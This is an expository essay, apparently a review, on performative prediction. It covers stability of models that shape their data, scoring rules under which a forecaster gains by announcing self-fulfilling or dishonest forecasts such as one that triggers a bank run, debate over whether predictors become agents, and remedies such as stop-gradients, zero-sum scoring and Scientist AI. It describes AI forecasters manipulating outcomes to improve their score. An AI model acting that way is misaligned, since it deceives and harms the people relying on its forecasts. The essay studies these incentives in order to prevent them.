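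Strong reactions also make stable models hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but there is probably no efficient method for finding it. Computing a Nash equilibrium is the best-known example. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

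Randomizing helps here as well. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that if a developer runs any no-regret learning algorithm and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people react. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Against the contrarian, one such algorithm announces the average of all outcomes so far instead of the latest outcome. Starting from 0.2, it announces 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. It settles near 0.5, whereas plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

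The number of models a developer must deploy matters in practice, because a platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day and still release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduced this number to roughly d × log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters and a tolerance of ε. Earlier methods needed a number polynomial in 1/ε. The guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, and Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which no mixture is even close to stable. This seriously limits the guarantee's use for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex.

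### Accurate forecasts for any reaction

Perdomo's 2025 paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to Morgenstern's question and answers it with an algorithm. The forecaster sees features x of a case, such as a patient's age and medical history, and announces a forecast p. The outcome y can depend on x and p in any way, even with jumps, as long as y is bounded and the forecast doesn't change x.

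Perdomo defines accuracy relative to a collection C of tests. Each test is a function c(x, p), and the forecaster passes with tolerance ε if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C.

If the only test is c = 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is all that Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, required. A test that equals 1 for patients over 60 and 0 for everyone else requires the forecasts for patients over 60 to be right on average. Tests that depend on p can check whether events with forecasts near 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. This kind of accuracy across many groups and forecast values is called multicalibration.

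The paper's example algorithm, K29, comes from earlier work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. It needs tests that vary continuously with p. Each round works as follows.

1. For a candidate forecast p, add up all past errors, outcome minus forecast, giving each a weight according to how closely its features and forecast resemble the current features and p. Call the total S(p).
2. If S(1) ≥ 0, announce 1. Otherwise, if S(0) ≤ 0, announce 0.
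3. In the remaining case S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative, so use bisection to find a p with S(p) = 0, and announce it.
4. Observe the outcome and add the new error to the record.

A positive S(p) means that similar forecasts have been too low in the past. The rule picks p so that (y − p) × S(p) is never positive, whatever y turns out to be, which stops new errors from reinforcing old ones. The total error on any test then grows only as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The proof uses the crossing argument for a continuous f, but applies it to S. People's reactions don't need to be continuous, because the forecaster computes S from its own records and can make it continuous by choosing a continuous measure of similarity.

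After n rounds, the forecaster has used n forecasting rules, one per round. To forecast a new case, it picks one of them at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is then at most

√(|C|/n) + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where |C| is the number of tests. With 10 tests, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.04. A million rounds reduce it to about 0.012.

How useful this guarantee is depends on which tests the builder chooses. Suppose the forecaster faces a contrarian and c = 1 is the only test. If all past errors get equal weight, K29 announces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the contrarian does the opposite every time. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5, so the forecaster passes even though every forecast was as wrong as possible. These forecasts would fail the test c = p, because the average of p(y − p) is −0.5.

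Passing a demanding set of tests isn't enough either. Perdomo shows this with an event that happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that randomizes between 0.5 and a number just above it can pass every bounded continuous test to within any tolerance. Its forecasts are always close to 0.5 and the event happens about half the time, so its expected squared error is about 0.25, which is close to the highest any forecaster could get on this problem. Always announcing 0, or always announcing 1, would make the outcome nearly certain and give an expected squared error of 0.01.

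This is a convincing argument against making accuracy the only goal, but it doesn't show that a forecaster should minimize squared error instead, because forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well here and lead to opposite outcomes.

### Learning from people who react

These methods all need data on how people respond, but the response can make the data less informative. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on a sample of people and then used on a wider population, when either group may react to its forecasts. They proved upper limits on how much worse the model can do on the population than the best available model. One term in these limits grows with m/n, where n is the sample size and m is the largest number of people in the sample who change in any one round. If a fixed share of the sample reacts, this term doesn't shrink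 to zero as the sample grows. It can also grow exponentially with the number of times the developer retrains on the same people.

In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfill the forecasts while everyone else defies them. A navigation company might test its app on San Francisco drivers who do whatever the app predicts, get excellent results, and then release it across the Bay Area to drivers who do the opposite.

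Rodemann and colleagues illustrated their limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. The resulting limit meant that, with 95% confidence, a model's average loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. Sampling error contributed 0.01 and the reaction contributed 0.29. A model that always forecasts 50% has a loss of 0.69 on this scale, so a reaction by 3% of the sample was enough to make the guarantee weak. In a simulation with another 41,585 job seekers, the limit grew as the job center assigned more of them to training.

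The researchers describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They proved that the guarantee gets weaker, which doesn't mean that the model does worse. The employment records also don't show that forecasts caused the 1,816 changes, since records of past forecasts are usually unavailable. The trade-off is still plausible, because a job center that trains everyone at high risk no longer sees what would have happened to them without training.

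Rodemann and colleagues advise deploying the model fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later rounds only to estimate how strongly the population will react. This is compatible with the advice to retrain until the model is stable, because the two apply to different data. The convergence proofs for retraining assume a fresh sample from the whole reacting population in each round, while Rodemann and colleagues consider a single sample that keeps reacting. A developer with access only to a test group should therefore be wary of retraining on it repeatedly, even if the model appears to stabilize.

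## Rewarding a forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

The usual way to get honest forecasts, from people or from machines, is to reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives a forecaster its best expected score for stating its true belief, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. Squared error is an example. If the event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

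q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. A weather forecaster can't change q, so the only way to lower the loss is to move p towards q.

Now suppose that a product launch succeeds with probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, because investors put in more money after a good forecast. Setting p = f(p) gives 0.6 as the only self-consistent forecast, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1 instead, the launch succeeds with probability 0.8. The error of 0.2 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss, but the outcome is less uncertain, so the other term falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the total is 0.2. Substituting f(p) for q gives a loss of 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster that minimizes its expected loss will therefore announce that success is certain, even though the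 launch then fails one time in five.

Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this score, announcing 1 is too risky because the penalty is infinite if the launch fails. The forecaster gets the highest expected score by announcing about 0.82, but the launch then succeeds with probability 0.71.

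The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose a road jams with probability 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the forecast probability of a jam. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5625, but a forecast of 0.545 gives the lowest expected squared error. Understating the risk attracts a few more drivers and raises the probability of a jam to 0.573, which makes the outcome slightly more predictable.

### How dishonest the best forecast can be

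Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule would solve this. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the event has probability q. A rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q, and strictly proper if q is the only best announcement. A forecast p is performatively optimal if it maximizes S(p, f(p)). They count a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent.

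Let G(p) = S(p, p), the expected score of a forecast that turns out to be correct. For a strictly proper rule, G always curves upwards, so it can't be flat, and some correct forecasts score better than others. If g is the slope of G and g′ is the rate at which that slope changes, then an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p).

The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if small changes in the forecast have no effect on the event (f′(p) = 0) or if p is at the lowest point of G (g(p) = 0).

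Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule has this problem. For any such rule and any p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which p* is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores better. The proof starts with f(p) = p, which makes every forecast self-consistent. Because G curves upwards, some forecast p′ scores better than p*. Tilting f very slightly towards p* makes p* the only self-consistent forecast but barely changes the score of p′, so p′ still beats p*. They also proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and honest.

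They also derived an upper limit on the error. With squared-error scoring and two outcomes, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the distance from p to 0.5, so it is never more than half that slope. If f(p) = 0.255 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.51, but the best-scoring forecast is again 1. The event then has probability 0.755, so the error is 0.245, just below the limit of 0.25. If the slope is 0.1, the error can't exceed 0.05.

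With two outcomes, a builder can make the error as small as they like by choosing a rule with a small g/g′ everywhere. If g(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K. To keep the error below 0.01 for slopes up to 0.5, K must be 50. But the penalty for a small mistake is proportional to g′, so this rule penalizes the same mistake about 4,000 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. An AI trained with it may predict poorly near 1/2, and an employer would have to pay a human expert millions of dollars in some cases and a few cents in others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

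With three outcomes, such as a price that can rise, fall or stay the same, even this is impossible. For weak reactions, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the reaction. Forecasts of two outcomes lie on a line, and G needs to curve sharply, relative to its slope, only along that line, whereas forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle, and G needs to curve sharply in every direction. Along a contour of G, the curvature is the slope divided by the contour's radius, so every contour would need a tiny radius. This is impossible because some contours have to stretch across the triangle.

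Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five outcomes, scored by squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, abandoning the other 52 runs because they took more than two minutes. The distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. A forecast that puts one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low is off by about 0.10. Random reaction functions are a poor guide to how strongly people react to real forecasts, but these results suggest that large errors don't require a specially constructed example.

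### Several honest forecasts

The incentive can do more harm when several forecasts would come true. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09. But an announcement of 1 does better than either, because it causes a run with probability 0.946 and has a loss of only 0.054. The best-scoring forecast therefore nearly guarantees a run, although an honest forecast of 0.1 was available that would have kept the risk at 10%.

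The exponential rule makes the forecast nearly honest but doesn't make the forecaster indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9. Since g is positive, G rises with p, so the rule rewards the highest self-consistent forecast most, while its mirror image most rewards the lowest. The choice of rule therefore determines which outcome the forecaster has a reason to bring about.

### Does training to predict produce an agent?

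These results describe which forecast scores best, but training doesn't always find it. *Predictors as Agents*, a post on an online forum, argued that a sufficiently powerful predictor would find it. Its example is a model that receives video from a camera in an AI laboratory and learns to predict what the camera will show next. The researchers consult the model when they choose projects and hire people, so its forecasts are accurate only if they stay true after the researchers read them. There will often be several such forecasts, and the post claimed that the model would output the one that scores best.

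For example, suppose Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and reads the model's prediction of what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumors about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. According to the post, the model would select whichever outcome is easier to predict.

The author later concluded that this argument was wrong. Suppose the model predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each comes true when predicted. The new training data then contain A and B in the same proportions as the model's output. Further training may improve the model's description of each story, but it doesn't shift the model towards B, even if B is easier to predict. The shares may drift, probably towards A, and forecasts that are simpler to learn will tend to have larger shares.

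The retraction seems right for ordinary supervised training, which adjusts a model to fit recorded outcomes. Training lowers the loss by using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast changes. In the product launch example, the gradient is −0.1 everywhere if we count the forecast's effect on the launch, which would push the forecast up to 1. But supervised training treats the recorded outcome as a fixed number, so the average gradient is 2(p − f(p)). This is zero at 0.6 and positive above it, so the forecast settles at 0.6. A reinforcement learner that tries different forecasts and repeats the ones that scored best will end up at 1, even though the scoring rule is the same.

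Much the same dispute arose over *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski's story about an all-purpose prediction machine that learns by something like gradient descent. One side argued that the machine would by default model itself as just another object in the world. It would not connect the forecast it was computing with the forecasts people read, so it would not look for self-fulfilling ones. The other side replied that if the training data include events the machine has influenced, training will favor models that find self-consistent forecasts, because those forecasts come true. A model that reuses its own prediction machinery to predict itself may also be simpler than one that stores the same information twice.

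Participants also described ways to reach a self-consistent forecast without searching for one. If a user tends to do whatever the machine predicts, the user's habits become more regular and the machine's forecasts become more confident, and each reinforces the other. A crude self-model could have a similar effect. If the machine models the box as always announcing the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips, then that forecast is the correct one to announce, which confirms the model. *FixDT*, a post about "fixed-point decision theory", offers a formal way to think about the problems in the story.

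These arguments give good reasons to expect self-consistent forecasts, but they don't show that the machine would choose among them to improve its score. That requires something to compare forecasts by the outcomes they cause. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers might train many models and keep the best scorers, or competition between companies might have the same effect. A model trained only on historical data might also recognize, once deployed, that it influences outcomes and start to exploit that influence.

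The last possibility is the hardest to settle. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, another forum post, argues that a generally intelligent system could work out how to influence its data without practicing this during training. A critic replied that the post had not proved that such a system would develop this aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as predictors and assumes that each output is the best prediction available, rather than an attempt to make later predictions easier. It also says that a language model might turn out to be an agent that maximizes long-run predictive accuracy. So a system trained only to predict need not become an agent, but a builder can't rule this out from the training objective alone.

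### Cutting the link between the forecast and the reward

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed having the forecaster predict a world that its answer can't influence, such as one in which nobody reads the answer. A builder could train it by hiding a random share of its answers and scoring only those. The forecaster then can't raise its score by influencing readers, and each question has only one correct answer.

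This design needs a lot of data, since a builder who hides 1% of the answers has to ask 100 questions to get one scored answer. A more basic problem is that the forecast may be wrong for the person who reads it. On the road above, a jam has probability 0.9 without a warning but only 0.36 once drivers have read a forecast of 0.9. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that a reader who has just learned the answer can't be in a world where nobody learned it. The design is still useful to someone who wants to know what would happen without intervention, such as a health agency deciding whether to start a vaccination campaign. It can fail if readers see related forecasts from the same system, because those forecasts may affect the event.

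A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as constant when computing the gradient. Here it keeps the forecast's effect on the event out of the training signal, while still letting people read the forecast. Supervised training on recorded outcomes already leaves this effect out, so using a stop-gradient takes almost no extra work. Treutlein and Hudson proved that, for a suitably smooth and strictly proper scoring rule, training this way with small steps converges to a self-consistent forecast if it starts close enough to that forecast and the slope of f there is below 1.

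The forecaster then has no incentive to cause a bank run, but it may still cause one. In the newspaper example, training that starts at a forecast of 0.5 moves to 0.1, and training that starts at 0.7 moves to 0.9. The starting point determines the final forecast, and probably nobody considered depositors when choosing it.

A developer can also undo a stop-gradient by accident. Treutlein and Hudson note that a program that learns the average score of each possible forecast and announces the one with the highest average is again optimizing S(p, f(p)). A developer who tests many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the lowest total loss may do the same, because the winner may have lowered its loss by changing events. The stop-gradient therefore has to be preserved throughout development, including outside the training code.

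### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's proposal applies to forecasts that influence events by helping somebody choose an action. The decision-maker asks for a separate forecast for each action, so the forecaster no longer has to guess how the decision-maker will react. But the forecaster can still lie about one action to get the decision-maker to take another. Hudson uses an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which a good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. If a forecaster with a logarithmic score is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1 and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely announces 0.2 for action 1, the decision-maker takes action 2, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56 because action 2's outcome is more predictable.

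Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, this problem affects every scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike. Other solutions would require the decision-maker to sometimes take even terrible actions, or to reward the forecaster according to an exact statement of the decision-maker's preferences.

Hudson instead uses two or more forecasters and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker takes the most favorable forecast for each action and picks the action that looks best. In the two-forecaster example, suppose one tells the truth and the other announces 0.2 for action 1. The decision-maker still takes action 1, and the liar's expected reward is −0.92 − (−0.69) = −0.22. If both lie, each gets zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth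 about action 1. A forecaster gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both scores equally.

Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasters are honest about that action. Only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. In a toy environment that rewarded manipulation, models trained with the zero-sum score didn't learn to manipulate. In models that had already learned to manipulate, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more fully than taking away the reward for it did.

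These are strong results, but the main proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The scores also don't depend on forecasts for actions that the decision-maker doesn't take, so forecasters have only a weak reason to be honest about those actions. And the proofs don't cover cases where the forecasts affect the event directly, as they do when the bank's depositors react to them. If changing one forecast by 10 percentage points moves the event's probability by more than 5 points in the same direction, a forecaster could gain by moving that probability away from its rival's forecast. The method therefore suits a private adviser better than a newspaper, whose readers may react to its forecasts.

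### Taking the choice away from the predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design called Scientist AI, which separates predicting from announcing. They train the predictor on a fixed dataset to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for those data, and nothing that happens after it announces a forecast can affect that training run. The predictor treats an announcement as an intervention, so it estimates the probability of a run if the announcement were set to 0.9 without treating the announcement as evidence about the bank. Repeating this for every possible announcement gives an estimate of the reaction function f.

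Separate code, called the scaffold, then looks for an announcement p that equals the predictor's estimate of f(p). If several values of p qualify, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. If none qualifies, it can announce the one that comes closest. It can also withhold a forecast if announcing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

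Bengio and colleagues want to keep the predictor from steering the outcome, and they illustrate the problem with a random walk. A counter repeatedly moves one step right or left. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for a right step, that becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, and the predictor could steer the counter by choosing among them. They require training to favor no future over an equally likely mirror image of it. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the counter towards +5 from both sides, although it could still steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

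For the proposal to work, the predictor needs accurate information about how people would react to announcements that nobody has made. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small experiments with self-fulfilling forecasts to the training data, but people may react differently when their savings are at stake. Their safety theorem is also conditional. It compares predictors with similar losses and limits the probability that training produces a dangerous one to the share that were dangerous before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small but can't compute either in practice. The design's main advantage is that somebody has to write down how the system chooses between forecasts.

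Heitzig wants to remove this choice too, by having the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any subset of it as their forecast, including the empty subset, which stands for no answer. Several sets may meet this condition, so the system reports the smallest, which the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees exists.

The calculation is simplest if the answer has to be an interval. Suppose the product launch would succeed with probability 0.4 if there were no forecast. Applying f repeatedly gives 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6, so the system reports the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. If a reader adopts any number in this interval, the true probability will also be in it. This shortcut works only if f never decreases and readers don't react more strongly to a range than to the numbers within it. If forecasts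 don't affect the event, the answer is a single number.

This approach makes forecasts less precise. For the road that drivers avoid after a warning, the interval has to contain 0.9, the risk without a forecast, and therefore also 0.36. The system would report 0.36 to 0.9, although 0.5625 is the only self-consistent single forecast and would be much more useful to a driver.

The answer also depends on what would happen without a forecast. Heitzig describes a startup with self-consistent success probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and a probability of 0.4 without a forecast. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. A variant that has to include all three gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The designer, not the predictor, has to pick a variant, and a founder who needs a single number has to pick one from the set.

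### The bank run under each remedy

Suppose that without a forecast the newspaper's bank would suffer a run with probability 0.3. The methods then give quite different results.

| Method | Announcement | Probability of a run | What determines the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimize squared error | 1 | 95% | The score |
| Predict as if nobody reads the answer | 0.3 | 25% | The risk without a forecast |
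| Stop-gradient | 0.1 or 0.9 | 10% or 90% | Where training starts |
| Scientist AI, choosing the least harm | 0.1 | 10% | The audited criterion |
| Smallest interval | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% to 25% | The risk without a forecast and the designer's rule |

Joint scoring isn't in the table because the depositors read the forecast themselves. It would apply if only a regulator read the forecasts and used them to decide whether to guarantee deposits. It would then remove the incentive to mislead the regulator, who would choose according to its own preferences.

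Predicting as if nobody reads the answer removes both the incentive and the choice, but it answers a different question. Stop-gradients and Scientist AI are meant to remove the incentive, but the choice remains. It depends on where training starts for stop-gradients, and on the people who write the criteria for Scientist AI. Reporting the smallest interval removes the predictor's choice but not necessarily its incentive. Heitzig relies on a separate network to estimate people's reactions, and developers have to train that network for accuracy alone, without letting it learn from which set the system reports.

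The difference is clearer for a weaker bank. If the risk without a forecast were 0.7, the smallest interval would be 0.7 to 0.9, and the forecast for a world without readers would be 0.7. Scientist AI with the least-harm criterion would still announce 0.1, and the forecast would still come true. The depositors would probably want this, but the system would be using its forecast to prevent a run, so its builders would have to judge the forecast as a decision as well as a prediction.

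## Choosing an action when the program can predict its own choice

An agent that predicts the result of each option may also be able to predict which option it will take. The philosophers Spohn and Levi reject predictions of one's own choice, and Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. In the weak version, the agent never gives an option a probability of exactly zero or one. In the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defend, it gives its options no probabilities at all. The weak version would be enough to avoid the 0/0 problem, in which an agent can't evaluate an option it is certain not to take.

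### The argument from betting odds

Philosophers often measure probabilities by betting rates. If a bet pays 200 if it rains, and someone would buy or sell it for 90, their betting rate for rain is 90/200, so their probability of rain is 0.45. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Spohn argues that nobody has a betting rate for their own options.

Suppose a diner can have red wine, worth 5, or white wine, worth 8. A friend offers a bet that costs 6 and pays 10 if the diner has red. The net gain of 4 makes red worth 9, so the diner should take the bet and have red. If the friend instead offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 3, the net gain of 2 makes red worth only 7, so the diner should refuse. The diner therefore accepts a bet whose cost is 0.6 of its payout and refuses one whose cost is 0.33 of its payout, although the second bet has better odds. The choice depends only on the net gain, so no ratio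 of cost to payout can serve as the diner's probability of having red.

The arithmetic is right, but the bet changes the thing it is supposed to measure. Without a bet the diner will have white, and a stranger at the next table could bet on that at a stable rate. The diner's own rates are also stable if the stakes are below 3, because bets that small don't change the choice. At those stakes, a diner who is certain of choosing the better wine has a rate of 0 for red and 1 for white. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) similarly concludes that the thesis holds if betting behavior defines what a probability is, but fails under a trivial extension of that definition, and that much of the dispute is about terminology. The definition matters even less for a program, because a programmer can read the number that its predictor outputs.

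Levi's other argument is that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own actions are useless for choosing between them. The formula for expected utility contains the probability of each outcome given the action, but not the probability of the action. The philosopher James Joyce uses the same fact to defend self-prediction. Since the probability of an action isn't in the formula, it can't lead the agent to reason that it should do something because it will probably do it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi also rejects Rabinowicz's suggestion that the thesis would matter little to decision theory and game theory.

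A ban on self-prediction also has side effects, several of which Hájek lists in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. If he has a twin who will choose as he does, he can't assign probabilities to the twin's choice. And if he makes a well-founded forecast of what a stranger will do, then discovers that he is the stranger, he has to drop the forecast.

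An agent may also break the ban without noticing, as a calculation in Rabinowicz's paper implies. Suppose the agent knows that another program predicts whether it will cooperate. The program is right nine times in ten whichever action the agent takes, and also nine times in ten whichever forecast the program makes. If a is the probability that the agent cooperates and b the probability that the program forecasts cooperation, then

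a = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) and b = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a).

The only solution is a = b = 0.5, so the agent's belief about the predictor's accuracy alone determines the probability it assigns to its own choice.

Rabinowicz describes a milder reading of the thesis that is easier to implement. One module forecasts everything, including the agent's choice, and a separate module makes the choice without access to the forecast of that choice. This avoids the side effects, as long as the second module can't infer that forecast from the others.

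### The argument from defiance

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, a contrarian who will do something only if the announced probability of his doing it is below 50%. A machine might predict people with 99% accuracy when they don't see its predictions, but it can't show Bob a correct one. Bob could also make the predictions himself, if he is good at forecasting his actions and inclined to do the opposite of what he forecasts.

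Bob's case shows only that some agents have no correct forecast of their own actions in some situations, which is a much weaker claim than Spohn and Levi's thesis. The diner does have a correct forecast, white wine with probability 1, and it stays correct after the diner has made it. As the post points out, Joyce's defense doesn't cover Bob, because Bob enjoys defying predictions, so his forecast of himself is a legitimate reason for him to act. But a builder can decide whether an agent's payoff depends on its forecasts of itself.

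*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) examines several arguments against self-prediction and finds that none of them justifies banning it entirely. A narrower claim about reasons probably survives. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), people can form a view of their own future by predicting or by deciding, but a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely, while a decision rests on reasons for acting. An agent should therefore not use "I will take option A" as a premise when it compares A with B, though keeping that premise out is harder than it sounds.

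### How an agent proves that it should take five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant work through an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by proving what each choice yields. In simplified form, the agent and its environment are these two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

```
agent():
    search, up to a time limit, for a proof of
        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
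         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

universe():
    return agent()
```

The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five pays more, but if the time limit is long enough, it always takes the five.

The problem arises because, in formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent doesn't return 10, the sentence "if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0" is true, and it would still be true with any other number in place of 0. The rest follows from Löb's theorem, which states that, for any sentence P, if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let S be the sentence "if agent() = 5 then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0".

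1. Suppose S has a proof that the search can find.
2. In S, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, which makes the second half of S true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing except the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
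7. The search finds the proof, and the agent returns 5.

Because the search has a time limit, the full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which holds if the limit is high enough.

S is true because the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five because it has proved S. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a spurious proof. If S had no proof, the agent would take the ten and S would be false, which is just as consistent. S therefore resembles a self-fulfilling forecast of a bank run, except that Löb's theorem determines which outcome occurs. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it would get.

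People can have equally strange beliefs about options they reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the ten and thinks they would have to be blind to take the five. This belief is harmless because the five is the worse option.

### Repairs

One fault of this agent is that it treats the two bills differently, taking the five if it finds a certain proof and the ten otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for a proof of what both bills yield, trying shorter proofs first, and acts on the first it finds. In this simple universe, the shortest proof derives the bills' actual values, so the agent takes the ten. But if a programmer replaces the universe with an equivalent program whose behavior is much harder to establish, that proof gets longer, while the spurious one hardly does because it bypasses the complicated part. The agent may then find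 the spurious proof first, so ordering the search by length can fail on hard problems.

A stronger repair is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take one of them, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately. If the formal system proves only true sentences, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would then take it. The diagonal argument, which limits what a predictor can do, is useful here because it prevents the agent from knowing its choice before it compares its options.

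The rule also prevents the spurious proof. The system can easily prove from the code that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10. If it could also prove that the agent gets 0 in that case, the two results together would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, and no such proof exists. If the proof searches have time limits, the chicken rule's search has to run somewhat longer than the payoff search, so that it would find the combined proof.

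In a sound system, the agent never triggers the rule to take the ten if it proves that it won't, but the rule still matters. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that would defect if it proved its own cooperation, and notes that this would happen only if arithmetic were inconsistent. A builder can't replace the rule with a milder one. Suppose the agent stopped with an error message when it proved that it wouldn't take the ten. Its code would then guarantee that if the statement "the agent doesn't take the ten" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement would be provable, so the agent would stop with an error every time.

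A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, removes the time limits. To find out whether a sentence has a proof, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches all possible proofs and stops if it finds one for that sentence. The agent applies the chicken rule to every option, then asks which payoffs it can prove for each. It can't find two different payoffs for one option, since together they would prove that it doesn't take that option. The order of the search therefore no longer matters, and the agent takes the best option whenever the system can prove the true payoff of every option. No computer can contain a halting oracle, so a real search can only approximate this result.

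Real agents can't be certain what they will do, because their hardware is never perfectly reliable. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty doesn't remove the need for these methods, contrary to a common suggestion. An agent that is 95% confident it faces the choice between the bills can still find the spurious proof for the 95% case. An uncertain agent can also have unreasonable expectations about an action it doesn't take. In their example, an agent always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would make other mistakes too, and this may be its only reason for going left. They get better results with a rule, roughly the chicken rule applied to probabilities, that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its choice. The agent can then learn from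 experience what the other action does.

### Troll Bridge

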